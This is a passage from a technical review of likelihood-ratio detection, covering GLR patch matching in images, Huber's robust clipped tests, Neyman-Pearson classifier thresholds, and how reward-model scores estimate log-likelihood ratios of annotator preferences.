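Deledalle compared the GLR with six other criteria on a dictionary of 196 patches of 8 by 8 pixels from a standard test photograph. The noise was strong, with an overall signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 decibel (dB), so the signal had about 1.26 times the power of the noise. Across 200 repetitions with gamma and Poisson noise, the GLR detected the most mismatches at low false-alarm rates. The Bayesian likelihood ratio did less well, perhaps because its prior contained no real information about images. Criteria that used only the numerator did worse than guessing.

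Variance stabilization also performed worse than the GLR. This older method transforms the pixel values so that the noise has roughly the same variance everywhere, then compares patches by their squared differences. The usual transformation is the logarithm for gamma noise and a square root for Poisson noise, which no transformation stabilizes exactly. The transformation corrects the variance of the noise but not the rest of its distribution, and it distorts the contrast of the underlying patches.

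The differences were much smaller in a practical task, image denoising. Deledalle used each criterion in non-local means, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels whose surrounding patches look similar. He measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the mean squared error of the restored image falls. On 12 standard images with strong noise, the GLR beat variance stabilization every time, but only by about 0.05 dB on average for gamma noise and 0.1 dB for Poisson noise. A gain of 0.1 dB reduces the mean squared error by about 2%. Ordinary squared differences did worse, typically by about 0.6 dB for gamma noise, and on one image they removed hardly any noise.

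With medium noise, variance stabilization caught up with the GLR. It was within 0.03 dB on every image with gamma noise and slightly better on all 12 images with Poisson noise. The theory might suggest that the GLR's lead would grow as the noise weakened, because its guarantees are for weak noise. But those guarantees concern detecting whether two noise-free patches are exactly equal, which is not quite what denoising requires. Two patches of a photograph are almost never identical, and averaging nearly identical ones still helps. When the noise is weak, the GLR detects small differences that a denoising program should ignore. Deledalle suggests testing whether the noise-free patches are close rather than equal, but leaves this for future work.

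Deledalle used the original clean image to choose the best setting for each criterion, which gave every method the same advantage in these comparisons. In practice, a user would have to choose the setting without the clean image.

Deledalle also tested the GLR on two problems involving pairs of images. In stereo vision, a program estimates depth from how far each patch shifts between two views. Replacing squared differences with the GLR reduced the typical error in the shift from 1.78 to 1.34 for gamma noise, and from 1.50 to 1.37 for Poisson noise. The other problem was measuring the speed of the Argentière glacier in the French Alps from two satellite radar images taken 22 days apart. Squared differences gave an average speed of 20.7 centimeters a day. The GLR gave a lower speed, for which the thesis gives two figures, 12.3 and 15.4 centimeters a day. According to Deledalle, experts and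 GPS measurements supported the GLR's estimates.

No criterion was ideal for the glacier because the illumination had changed between the two images. Deledalle proposed treating the contrast change as another unknown in the test, which the 2013 paper does.

### Matching a template at any contrast

Suppose that a clean template has pixel values a₁, …, aₙ. The null hypothesis is that the noisy patch shows the template with some contrast α and some background level β:

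xᵢ = αaᵢ + β + noise.

The tester doesn't know α or β under the null. Under the alternative, the noise-free patch can be anything else, so the tester doesn't know any of its n pixel values.

For Gaussian noise, a short calculation gives the GLR. Under the alternative, the best-fitting patch is the noisy patch itself. It leaves no error, so the exponential part of its likelihood equals 1. Under the null, the best α and β are those that minimize

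Σ (xᵢ − αaᵢ − β)²,

which is the ordinary problem of fitting a straight line. Write x̄ and ā for the average pixel values of the patch and the template. The solution is

α = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ (aᵢ − ā)²  and  β = x̄ − αā.

Let E = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² be the centered energy of the patch, which measures how much its pixels vary around their average. Let r be the correlation coefficient between the patch and the template, which image-processing researchers call the normalized correlation. A fitted line accounts for a share r² of the variation, so the remaining squared error is (1 − r²)E. The constants in front of the two likelihoods cancel, leaving

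−log GLR = (1 − r²) · E / 2σ².

Normalized correlation is often used by itself to match templates because it doesn't change with contrast or background level. The GLR uses the same correlation but multiplies the unexplained share of the variation by the strength of the patch relative to the noise.

If the template is correct, (1 − r²)E/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, whatever the values of α and β. With Gaussian noise, the false-alarm rate is therefore exact even when the signal is weak. For a patch of 64 pixels, the chi-squared value exceeds 81.4 5% of the time, so the 5% threshold on −log GLR is half that, 40.7.

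Here are two patches that correlation and the GLR rank in opposite orders:

| | Strong patch | Weak patch |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the template | .9 | .2 |
| Centered energy, in noise variances | 630 | 63 |
| −log GLR | 60 | 30 |
| Result of the 5% GLR test | Reject the match | Accept the match |

The template leaves 19% of the strong patch's energy unexplained, even though their correlation of .9 suggests an excellent match. The unexplained energy is about 120 noise variances, roughly twice what noise alone would produce. The weak patch hardly resembles the template, but 64 pixels of pure noise have an average centered energy of 63 noise variances, so there is no sign that the patch contains anything besides noise that the template fails to explain.

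For a single patch, both methods choose the same template from a dictionary. E and σ² are the same for every template, so the template with the highest r² also has the lowest −log GLR. The methods differ when a program applies one threshold to many patches. If a patch matches and its signal energy is 320 noise variances, its correlation with the template is typically about .92. If the signal energy is only 32 noise variances, the correlation of an equally correct match falls to about .59. A correlation threshold of .8 would usually accept the first patch and reject the second, while the GLR test rejects each 5% of the time.

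Unlike normalized correlation, the GLR needs an accurate estimate of the noise level. If the tester underestimates the noise's standard deviation by 10%, the false-alarm rate in the 64-pixel example rises from 5% to about 34%. Because the correlation is squared, the formula accepts a photographic negative of the template as readily as the template itself. A user who doesn't want this has to restrict α to positive values.

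### What changes when "match" is the null

In Deledalle, Denis and Tupin's tests, the null hypothesis is a match rather than pure noise, so a false alarm means rejecting a true match. The 5% limit on false alarms controls how many correct templates the program rejects, but not how many wrong ones it keeps.

Changing the null reverses both results in the table. Suppose the null is a flat patch with noise, and the alternative is the template at some contrast. The logarithm of the GLR in favor of the template is then r²E/2σ², with a 5% threshold of about 1.9. The test detects the template in the strong patch, which scores 255, but not in the weak patch, which scores 1.3. These results are consistent with those in the table because the template explains most of the strong patch but not all of it, perhaps because another object is partly in view, and almost none of the weak patch.

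Weak signals are a problem when the null hypothesis is that the patch matches the template. A completely flat patch is the same as any template at zero contrast, so it satisfies the null hypothesis for every template. If a patch of pure noise is tested against a dictionary of 196 templates at the 5% level, about 186 of them will be accepted.

Matching isn't much more reliable when the patch contains a faint pattern. Take a 64-pixel pattern, half positive and half negative, with an amplitude of half the noise standard deviation. A matched filter, which is built for this specific pattern, distinguishes it from noise 99% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. But when the same patch is compared with an unrelated template, the GLR test rejects the template only about 38% of the time, because its alternative hypothesis includes every possible pattern.

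Similarly, a 5% test whose null hypothesis is that an AI output is good does not limit the rate at which bad outputs pass, and that rate can be very high when the score contains little information.

### Gamma and Poisson noise

Brightness can't be negative when the noise follows a gamma or Poisson distribution. A convenient contrast change that respects this is ûᵢ = βaᵢ^α, where β is positive. It multiplies and shifts the logarithm of the template, much as α and β do to the template itself in the Gaussian case. With the best-fitting values of α and β, the scores are

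−log GLR = L · Σ log(ûᵢ/xᵢ) for gamma noise, and

−log GLR = Σ xᵢ log(xᵢ/ûᵢ) for Poisson noise.

In general there is no formula for the best α, so a computer has to find it by successive approximation.

For gamma noise, taking logarithms turns the problem into fitting a straight line with noise of constant variance. This is variance stabilization again, and it lets the program use the Gaussian formula as an approximation. The approximation is imperfect because the logarithm of gamma noise is skewed. When L is 1, very dark pixels are much more common than a Gaussian model predicts. The skew decreases as L grows.

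Under Poisson noise, the threshold becomes unreliable at low counts. If two pixels each receive an average of 0.1 photons, both counts will usually be zero, and the pair will add nothing to the score. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms in bright areas would reject almost nothing in dark ones. In Deledalle's experiments with single pixels, selecting similar values by the GLR reduced Poisson noise by a constant amount only where the average count was above four.

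### How much the 2013 experiment shows

To test the contrast-invariant GLR, *Template Matching with Noisy Patches* again used a dictionary of 196 patches of 8 by 8 pixels from one image. The signal-to-noise ratio was about −3 dB, so the noise had about twice the power of the signal. The paper repeated the experiment 20 times with Gaussian, gamma and Poisson noise. The GLR ranked first, ahead of criteria based on normalized correlation. Its lead over those criteria is plausible even for Gaussian noise, because patches of different strengths need different correlation thresholds.

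In a denoising example, the GLR reached 27.53 dB and the competing criterion reached 27.42 dB. The 0.11 dB difference means the GLR's mean squared error was about 2.5% lower, which few people would notice in the restored image.

The experiment was small, with all the templates taken from one image, and it suited the GLR because the simulated noise followed exactly the distribution that the test assumed. The results support using the GLR when the noise is strong and its distribution is known, but they can't show how often the test would accept a wrong template in a new set of images.

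*Nonlocal Myriad Filters for Cauchy Noise Removal* (2017) extends the two-patch version to Cauchy noise, which produces frequent extreme values. Karimi (2019), in *Sparse and redundant signal representations for x-ray computed tomography*, reports that the GLR is the best criterion for patches with Poisson noise, although this review may rely on Deledalle and colleagues' own results.

### Learned matching and denoising

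Most research on denoising and matching ordinary photographs now uses neural networks, which learn from examples what images and noise look like, but they have not scored best in every comparison. De Silva (2020), in *A Critical Analysis of Patch Similarity Based Image Denoising Algorithms*, compared several methods on ten images with weak added Gaussian noise. BM3D, a 2007 method that groups similar patches and filters them together, averaged 38.20 dB; WNNM, a later patch-based method, averaged 38.50 dB; and DnCNN, a neural network from 2017, averaged only 36.25 dB. DnCNN is only one early network, so its score is poor evidence about the networks of 2025 and 2026. A more relevant study by Plötz and colleagues, which De Silva cites, found that BM3D clearly outperformed several newer methods on photographs with real noise, even though those methods had done well on simulated noise.

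Likelihood-based matching remains in use where scientists understand the noise and need to control false alarms, as in Giammar and colleagues' searches for molecules in cells. It can also be combined with learning, as in Flasseur and colleagues' planet detector, which uses a learned noise model with a GLR test. Deledalle, Denis and Tupin moved in a similar direction in 2017, when they and Tabti published MuLoG, a method that takes logarithms of radar data so that denoisers designed for Gaussian noise can process it. Users can therefore switch to better Gaussian denoisers without deriving a new likelihood for each one.

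No published study seems to compare the contrast-invariant GLR directly with a modern learned matcher. A network has a clear advantage when two views of an object differ in ways that α and β cannot describe, such as a change of angle or a shadow across half the patch. The GLR would reject such a match if the signal were strong enough, because its null hypothesis allows only for changes in contrast and brightness.

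## Detection when the noise model is wrong, from 1965 onward

An astronomer can check a noise model against blank sky. Many testers have no such check, and a small sample of noise may not contain the rare extreme values that matter most. The Neyman-Pearson lemma guarantees nothing in these cases, but since the 1960s statisticians have developed tests whose guarantees hold even if the assumed distributions are only approximately right.

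### How a wrong model breaks the guarantee

A matched filter designed for a false-alarm rate of 0.001 has a threshold of 3.09 standard deviations. If the noise's true standard deviation is 25% higher than assumed, the threshold is only 3.09/1.25 = 2.47 true standard deviations. The false-alarm rate is then about 0.0067, almost seven times the intended rate.

Outliers do their damage at strict thresholds. Suppose that the tester has the right standard deviation for 99% of measurements, but the other 1% have ten times as much noise. For a test on a single measurement, the false-alarm rates are:

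| Intended rate | Noise 25% stronger than assumed | 1% of measurements ten times as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.4% | 5.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.67% | 0.48% |
| 1 in a million | 71 in a million | about 3,200 in a million |

Outliers are hardly noticeable at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but at one in a million they cause almost all the false alarms. Searching a large image requires thresholds this strict, and heavy-tailed scoring errors create a similar problem when people keep the best of many AI outputs.

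Overestimating the noise reduces power instead. A matched filter detects the 64-pixel pattern 82% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 0.001, but only 55% of the time if the assumed standard deviation is 25% too high.

If the noise is Gaussian and only its assumed level is wrong, correlation still ranks patches in the best possible order. The ROC curve is the same, but the threshold puts the tester at the wrong point on it, which the tester can correct using only samples of pure noise. If the assumed shape of the distribution is wrong, the ranking may be poor, and changing the threshold can't improve it.

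### Huber's clipped likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratios of independent observations are multiplied together, so one extreme ratio can outweigh all the others. In *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965), Peter Huber proposed limiting each ratio before multiplying.

Suppose a measurement has a mean of 0 under the null and 1 under the alternative, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The log-likelihood ratio of a measurement x is then x − 0.5. Nine measurements are 0, so each contributes −0.5, but a faulty sensor gives a tenth measurement of 12.5, which contributes +12. The total is +7.5, so the data are about 1,800 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. But 12.5 is extremely improbable under both hypotheses, and it favors the alternative only because it is less improbable there. If the tester clips every log-ratio at plus or minus 2, the total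 becomes −4.5 + 2 = −2.5, which favors the null by about 12 to 1.

Huber proved that clipping is the best possible protection against certain kinds of error. He replaced each hypothesis with a neighborhood of distributions around a nominal one, p₀ or p₁, and considered two kinds of neighborhood:

- In a contamination neighborhood, a share 1 − ε of the observations follows the nominal distribution and a share ε can follow any distribution at all.
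- In a total-variation neighborhood, the true probability of every event is within ε of its nominal probability.

The aim is a minimax test, which makes the worst-case error as small as possible. Huber found it by identifying a least favorable pair, the two distributions, one from each neighborhood, that are hardest to tell apart. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, give the formulas for contamination. With L(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x), a lower limit c₁ and an upper limit c₂, they are

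q₀(x) = (1 − ε) p₀(x) where L(x) < c₂, and (1 − ε) p₁(x)/c₂ elsewhere;

q₁(x) = (1 − ε) p₁(x) where L(x) > c₁, and (1 − ε) c₁ p₀(x) elsewhere.

The limits c₁ and c₂ are the values that make the total probability equal 1 under both q₀ and q₁. The ratio q₁/q₀ equals the original likelihood ratio where that ratio lies between c₁ and c₂, c₁ where it is lower, and c₂ where it is higher. The clipped test is therefore an ordinary likelihood-ratio test between q₀ and q₁.

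The proof that this test is minimax uses the 1933 lemma:

1. Take a single observation and a test that rejects when L(x) > t, where t lies between c₁ and c₂. Contamination can add at most ε to the false-alarm rate, so under any null distribution in the neighborhood the rate is at most (1 − ε)P₀(L > t) + ε.
2. The distribution q₀ reaches this maximum, because all its contamination lies where L exceeds c₂. In the same way, q₁ has the highest possible probability of a miss.
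3. With several independent observations, each clipped log-ratio tends to be larger under q₀ than under any other null distribution in the neighborhood, so their sum does too. The same holds in reverse for q₁. The test therefore makes the most errors when the data come from q₀ and q₁.
4. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate under q₀ has greater power against q₁. Any rival with the same worst-case false-alarm rate must therefore have a worst-case power that is no better.

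The tester now needs to know the distributions only to within ε, but the guarantee is for the worst case in that neighborhood rather than for the distributions that produced the data.

### Outliers in images

Image-processing researchers often model outliers with the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has tails so heavy that it has no mean or variance. Half of its values lie within one scale parameter, γ, of the center. Averaging doesn't reduce Cauchy noise, because the average of 64 values has the same distribution as one value. If a flat pattern adds γ/2 to each of 64 pixels, a correlation test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% detects it about 0.1% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

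The likelihood ratio for Cauchy noise would work far better, but it is not a correlation, so a program cannot use the fast methods that compute correlations at every position in an image at once. Denis, Ferrari and colleagues (2016), in *Fast and robust detection of a known pattern in an image*, solved this problem with a locally optimal detector, which is the most powerful test for very faint patterns. If f is the probability density of the noise, the log-likelihood ratio for a faint pattern is approximately proportional to

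Σ sᵢψ(xᵢ), where ψ(x) = −f′(x)/f(x).

For Gaussian noise, ψ(x) = x/σ² and the sum is the ordinary correlation. For Cauchy noise, ψ(x) = 2x/(x² + γ²), which peaks at x = γ and then falls, so a pixel with a value of 100γ counts 2% as much as one with a value of γ. The program transforms each pixel once and then correlates the transformed image with the template, which is almost as fast as ordinary correlation. Other outlier-resistant criteria are typically several orders of magnitude slower.

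At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the locally optimal detector finds the flat 64-pixel pattern about a third of the time. In numerical experiments, Denis and colleagues found that their locally optimal detector performed well despite outliers. But such a detector approximates the likelihood ratio for faint patterns, so it can fail on bright ones. If the flat pattern adds 10γ to each pixel instead of γ/2, the detector treats the pattern's own pixels as outliers and almost never finds it, although the full likelihood ratio would detect it easily.

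A program that compares two noisy patches needs similar protection. *Nonlocal Myriad Filters for Cauchy Noise Removal* derives the GLR for this case, in which the dissimilarity of two patches x and y is

−log GLR = Σ 2 log[1 + ((xᵢ − yᵢ)/2γ)²].

The logarithm reduces the influence of outlying pixels. Suppose two matching nine-pixel patches differ by γ at eight pixels and by 100γ at the ninth, an outlier, while two patches that don't match differ by 10γ at every pixel. With natural logs, the Cauchy score is about 14.8 for the matching pair and 41.5 for the other. A lower score means a better match, so this ranking is correct. The sum of squared differences ranks them the wrong way round, with 10,008γ² for the matching pair and 900γ² for the other.

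The formula requires the noise scale γ. Laus, Pierre and Steidl, who derived the formula, estimated γ from parts of the image that appeared constant. To find those parts, they tested whether the rank order of neighboring pixels was random, because ordinary correlation coefficients are unreliable for Cauchy noise. On one standard photograph, their estimate was 5.53 when the true value was 5. Small samples make such errors likely. In their simulations with 100 noise values, the estimate was typically off by about 14%.

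They tested the similarity measure only as part of a denoising program. On a photograph of boats, combining 40 similar patches gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.99 dB, compared with 27.53 dB for combining neighboring pixels, which is equivalent to a 29% lower mean squared error. Both versions used a filter designed for Cauchy noise, so the comparison shows the value of looking for similar patches, not how much the Cauchy formula improves on squared differences.

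### What robustness costs

Clipping discards information, which is wasteful if there are no outliers. For Gaussian measurements whose means under the two hypotheses are one standard deviation apart, the best clipping limits are:

| Share of outliers the test allows for | Limits on each log-ratio | Extra data needed if there are no outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | ±2 | 1% |
| 4.5% | ±1 | 11% |
| 12.6% | ±0.5 | 27% |
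| 27.7% | 0 | No amount is enough |

The extra data is the increase in sample size that the clipped test needs to match the unclipped test when both have very low error rates. Protecting against a few outliers takes little extra data, but the amount grows as their share rises. The limits of ±2 in the earlier example are ideal for only 0.3% contamination. A tester who expected one bad measurement in ten would clip at about ±0.62.

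At 27.7% contamination, the two neighborhoods first share a distribution, so no test can do better than guessing in the worst case, however many observations it uses. For total-variation neighborhoods, Saha and Ramdas put this limit at half the total-variation distance between the nominal distributions, which is 19% in the Gaussian example. The contamination limit is lower for fainter signals, about 16% if a pattern adds only half a standard deviation to each pixel.

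The outliers that cause this failure need not look unusual. In *Minimax Robust Detection*, Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) calculated the worst-case outliers for two Gaussian distributions with 25% contamination, close to the limit of about 28% in their example. The outliers fell in the same range as the clean data and resembled clean data from the opposite hypothesis, so a program that deletes extreme values would miss them. Fauß and colleagues give the example of a defective sensor whose readings hover around a small, ordinary-looking value.

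Allowing for too much error can also make a test erratic. In another of their examples, the neighborhoods were so large that the best test ignored many observations. Its likelihood ratio was often exactly 1, and its false-alarm rate was about 12.5% or 50.7%, depending on how the tester treated ties.

The tester must also choose ε and cannot determine it from data on the nominal distributions alone. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) constructed distributions with three outcomes for which a small underestimate of ε makes the clipped test no better than guessing. The sum of its two error probabilities approaches 1 as the sample grows. A small overestimate can multiply the number of observations needed by a large factor.

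These are deliberately difficult cases. Vallinayagam and colleagues also proved that sufficiently low contamination increases the required sample size by at most a constant factor. They found little difference between contamination that adds bad observations, removes good ones or does both, provided that ε can change by a modest factor. For example, total-variation errors of size ε require at most a constant factor more data than added outliers at 2ε.

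Robust tests are harder to design when there are more than two hypotheses, such as when a program must decide which of many templates a patch shows. Fauß and colleagues explain that making one pair of distributions harder to tell apart can make another pair easier to tell apart, so in general no single set of distributions is least favorable for every kind of mistake. A program can run a robust test on each pair of templates, but the combined result no longer has an overall minimax guarantee.

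### Choosing which errors to allow

Contamination is a good model for an instrument that usually works and occasionally fails badly. Often, though, every observation comes from a distribution slightly different from the assumed one. According to *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (2007), Neyman-Pearson tests may perform much worse even when the model is only moderately wrong. The paper measures model error by relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions when the data come from one of them.

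The choice of neighborhood affects what a tester can guarantee. In *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, Gül (2026) derives tests that are minimax for any sample size under two kinds of neighborhood. The first is a total-variation neighborhood whose ε can differ between the null and the alternative, which is useful when the tester knows more about the noise than about the signal. The second is a density band, which allows any probability density between a lower and an upper curve.

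With density bands, the best test can take forms other than clipping. If the upper curve rules out extreme outliers, the test may reduce the weight of very large likelihood ratios rather than cap them. It may also ignore observations whose ratio is close to 1, because small errors in the model could account for such weak evidence and would add up over many observations.

For KL neighborhoods, no ordinary minimax test exists for every sample size. A randomized test can be minimax for a single observation, but this guarantee does not extend to several. In *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (2026), Gül derives asymptotically minimax tests, which have the best worst-case performance as the sample grows. They cover KL neighborhoods and a related family based on the α-divergence, with Neyman-Pearson versions for KL neighborhoods. An earlier test by Dabak and Johnson is not asymptotically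 minimax. *On Robust Hypothesis Testing with respect to the Hellinger Distance* (2025) studies neighborhoods based on another measure of how much two distributions differ.

Some researchers have no formula for the nominal distributions, so they build neighborhoods around samples instead. A Wasserstein neighborhood contains every distribution that a tester could produce by moving the sample's probability a limited distance. Other versions limit the error in the mean and other averages, or compare distributions with kernel functions. These approaches suit learned scorers better than a formula for sensor noise does, but the tester still has to choose the neighborhood's size.

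Huber's test has the best trade-off between the two errors, but Saha and Ramdas point out that he did not explain how to set its thresholds for a chosen false-alarm rate α. They give a method for data that arrive one observation at a time, using a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 under every distribution in the null neighborhood. For contamination neighborhoods, the clipped ratio q₁/q₀ is such a quantity. The tester multiplies its values over successive observations and rejects the null if the product ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test. Under the null, this happens with probability at most α, so the tester can check the product after every observation without pushing the false-alarm rate above α.

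A test designed for the worst case can still be slow when the true alternative is easy to detect. Saha and Ramdas (2026) address this in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* for data with a fixed number of possible outcomes. Their null is a total-variation neighborhood, and their alternative is every distribution outside it. Before each observation, their test estimates the true distribution from earlier data and calculates the best clipped ratio for that estimate. As α shrinks toward zero, the average number of observations needed approaches that of a tester who knew the true distribution from the start.

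Having to learn the distribution weakens the evidence in small samples. With five possible outcomes and 100 observations, the logarithm of the program's evidence is on average at most 15.3 lower than that of a tester who knows the true distribution. If that tester would gain 0.5 per observation, or 50 in total, the program gains at least 34.7 on average, and a 5% test needs only 3.0. If the tester would gain only 0.1 per observation, or 10 in total, the bound does not guarantee any evidence.

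The false-alarm guarantee in Saha and Ramdas's 2024 method also holds when the contamination changes in response to earlier data, as long as the distribution of each new observation stays within ε of a null distribution. A model that learns from a scorer's scores has no such limit, since it can change all of its outputs.

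## Learned scores as likelihood ratios: from trained classifiers to reward models

Most robust tests still start from an assumed distribution. Nobody can write down the probability that a language model will produce a particular wrong answer, but developers can collect outputs and ask people to label them. A classifier trained on those labels can estimate the likelihood ratio directly, without estimating either distribution separately.

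### How a classifier estimates a likelihood ratio

Suppose that a share π of the training outputs are good. Let p₁(x) be the probability of output x among good outputs and p₀(x) its probability among bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is good are

P(good | x) / P(bad | x) = [p₁(x) / p₀(x)] · [π / (1 − π)].

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio L(x), with "bad" as the null hypothesis. The second is the prior odds, so dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives L(x).

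Developers usually train classifiers with the logarithmic loss, which is −log q when the classifier gives probability q to the correct label. If outputs like x are good with probability η, a classifier that calls them good with probability q has an expected loss of

−η log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q).

This is smallest when q = η. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the classifier's output therefore approaches the true probability.

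For example, suppose half the training outputs are good and the classifier gives a new output a 90% chance of being good. The posterior odds are 9 and the prior odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If only 20% of the training outputs were good, the prior odds would be 0.25, and the same 90% would imply a likelihood ratio of 36.

Changing the share of good examples in the training data multiplies all the odds by the same constant, so it changes what a cut-off means but not how outputs are ranked. If the classifier trained on equal numbers of good and bad examples scores outputs for a task on which only 1% of attempts succeed, an output rated 90% has only about an 8% chance of being good. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* describes the same problem for classifiers whose cut-off comes from the class counts in the sample. That cut-off is wrong when the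 sample doesn't reflect the true proportions.

Other failures damage the ranking itself. The ratio is estimated from the outputs in the training data, and both p₀ and p₁ can change when a different model writes the outputs. The estimate is also poor for rare outputs, because the loss is an average over training examples and a large error on a rare kind of output barely changes it. Strict thresholds depend on those rare outputs, since a false-acceptance rate of 0.1% puts the threshold at the score that only one bad output in a thousand exceeds.

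Flexible classifiers are often overconfident as well. If a classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, it can keep lowering its loss by pushing its probabilities toward 0 and 1, even where the true ratio is moderate. This doesn't change the ranking if it stretches every log-ratio by the same factor, but it may stretch some more than others.

### Setting the threshold from held-out examples

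Neyman-Pearson classification uses labeled examples to limit one kind of error while making the other as rare as possible. *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) credits Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel with what was apparently the first theoretical study of it. Cannon and colleagues start with a fixed set of candidate classifiers and a limit α on the false-alarm rate. They discard any candidate whose false-alarm rate on the sample exceeds α by more than a small tolerance, then choose the one with the fewest misses from the rest. If the sample error rates are close to the true ones for every candidate, the chosen classifier's false-alarm rate is at most slightly above α, and its miss rate is at most slightly above that of the best candidate within the limit.

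Scott and Nowak reduced the number of examples needed for this guarantee. They also proved that if the set of candidates grows at a suitable rate as data accumulate, both error rates converge to those of the optimal test in the 1933 lemma. With a finite sample, the limit on false alarms holds only with high probability, because any learning method can fail on an unrepresentative sample.

The approach doesn't require the true share of each class, which can be hard to learn from training data. Scott and Nowak give the example of engineers who break machines on purpose to collect examples of faults, so the share of faults in their data is unrelated to how often machines fail. Developers who provoke a model into producing bad outputs to label have the same problem.

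Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a method that works with any scorer. To limit false acceptances, a developer would use it as follows:

1. Train the scorer, then use it to score n bad outputs that were not in the training data.
2. Sort these scores, take the kth lowest as the threshold, and pass only outputs that score above it.
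3. Calculate the probability that at least k of n independent scores fall in the lower 1 − α of the distribution, which is Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲαⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n. The true false-acceptance rate can exceed α only if this happens.
4. Use the smallest k for which this probability is at most δ, for example 5%.

The strictest threshold available is the highest of the n scores, and the probability that it is too low is (1 − α)ⁿ. The developer therefore needs

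n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 held-out bad outputs. A 0.1% limit requires 2,995, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if a threshold set at the highest held-out score can't guarantee the limit, no lower threshold can.

The obvious alternative is to set the threshold so that exactly 5% of the held-out bad outputs score above it. Tong and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the true false-positive rate was above 5% in about half of them. With 500 held-out bad outputs, 25 score above this threshold, but only 16 score above the safe one.

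This caution reduces power, especially in small samples. In Tong and colleagues' simulation, scores in each class are normally distributed, with means two standard deviations apart. A tester who knew the distributions could detect 64% of the good outputs at a 5% false-acceptance rate. The safe threshold typically detects about 57% with 500 held-out bad outputs and about 39% with the minimum of 59.

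Even these samples are hard to collect when failures are rare. Tong and colleagues applied the method to predicting mass killings by states, using 6,365 historical records, only 60 of which preceded a mass killing. Holding out half of the 60 leaves 30 examples, too few to support a limit below about 7.4% on missed killings, even at 90% confidence. They suggested a limit of 20% for a forecaster willing to accept false warnings in up to 40% of the other cases.

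The method guarantees a limit on one error rate, but Tong and colleagues note that proving the other is as low as possible requires assumptions about the distributions. The method also requires the held-out examples to be independent and to come from the same distribution as future ones. Mislabeled examples can also distort the threshold. With 2,995 held-out outputs and a 0.1% limit, the highest score sets the threshold, so a single good output mislabeled as bad could cause the scorer to reject most good outputs.

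### Scores derived from the lemma

In selective classification, a classifier labels each input and a second rule decides whether to use the label or abstain. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives this second rule from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, with the null hypothesis that the label is correct. The best score is then the input's probability among correctly labeled inputs divided by its probability among incorrectly labeled ones.

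Heng and Soh show that, under certain conditions, two common confidence scores rank inputs in the same order as this ratio. One is the classifier's highest class probability, d. If the classifier is calibrated, so that it is right 90% of the time when d is 90%, the odds that it is right are d/(1 − d), which rise with d. The other is the gap between the two highest logits, the raw scores that the classifier converts into probabilities. This gap equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two highest probabilities. When the remaining classes have almost no probability, it is close to the log of those odds.

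Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so Heng and Soh also estimate the likelihood ratio from the network's internal features. One score fits separate normal distributions to the features of correctly and incorrectly labeled training images, then compares a new image's distances to the two distributions after whitening. Another compares the new image's distances to the nearest correctly labeled and nearest incorrectly labeled training images. This second score doesn't assume the features are normally distributed, but it is optimal only in the limit as the number of examples grows.

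They tested the scores on two image classifiers, CLIP and EVA, using ordinary photographs mixed with harder images such as sketches and corrupted photographs. The table shows the average error rate among accepted images across all acceptance levels:

| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training images of any kind | 9.8% | 5.6% |
| Highest class probability | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Nearest correct images compared with nearest incorrect ones | 5.9% | 4.3% |
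| Logit gap | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Nearest-image comparison plus logit gap | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Normal-distribution comparison plus logit gap | 5.1% | 3.9% |

Modeling the classifier's mistakes as well as its successes reduced the nearest-image error by 40% for CLIP. But the logit gap, which requires no extra data, did better than either new score alone, and only the combinations beat it. The advantage was smaller on the text task of predicting ratings from Amazon reviews, where the best combination had an error of 11.9%, compared with 12.2% for the highest class probability.

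The combinations also need labeled data. With about one labeled image per class, the nearest-image combination was no better than the logit gap on the standard ImageNet photographs. Heng and Soh leave text-generating models to future work.

### What a reward model's score estimates

For open-ended tasks, annotators usually compare two outputs rather than label each one good or bad. The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 turns these comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

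P(A preferred) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Developers train the reward model with the logarithmic loss, so its score for each pair depends on the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the annotator's choice. Rearranging the formula gives

r(A) − r(B) = log [P(annotator prefers A) / P(annotator prefers B)].

A difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, so 88% of annotators should prefer A.

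This is also a log-likelihood ratio. The observation is the pair of outputs, the null hypothesis is "the annotator prefers B", and the alternative is "the annotator prefers A". If annotators see the two outputs in random order, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. Both hypotheses are about the annotator's preference, not whether A is good, so two wrong answers to a medical question can differ in score by 2 because one is more polite, and two excellent answers can have the same score.

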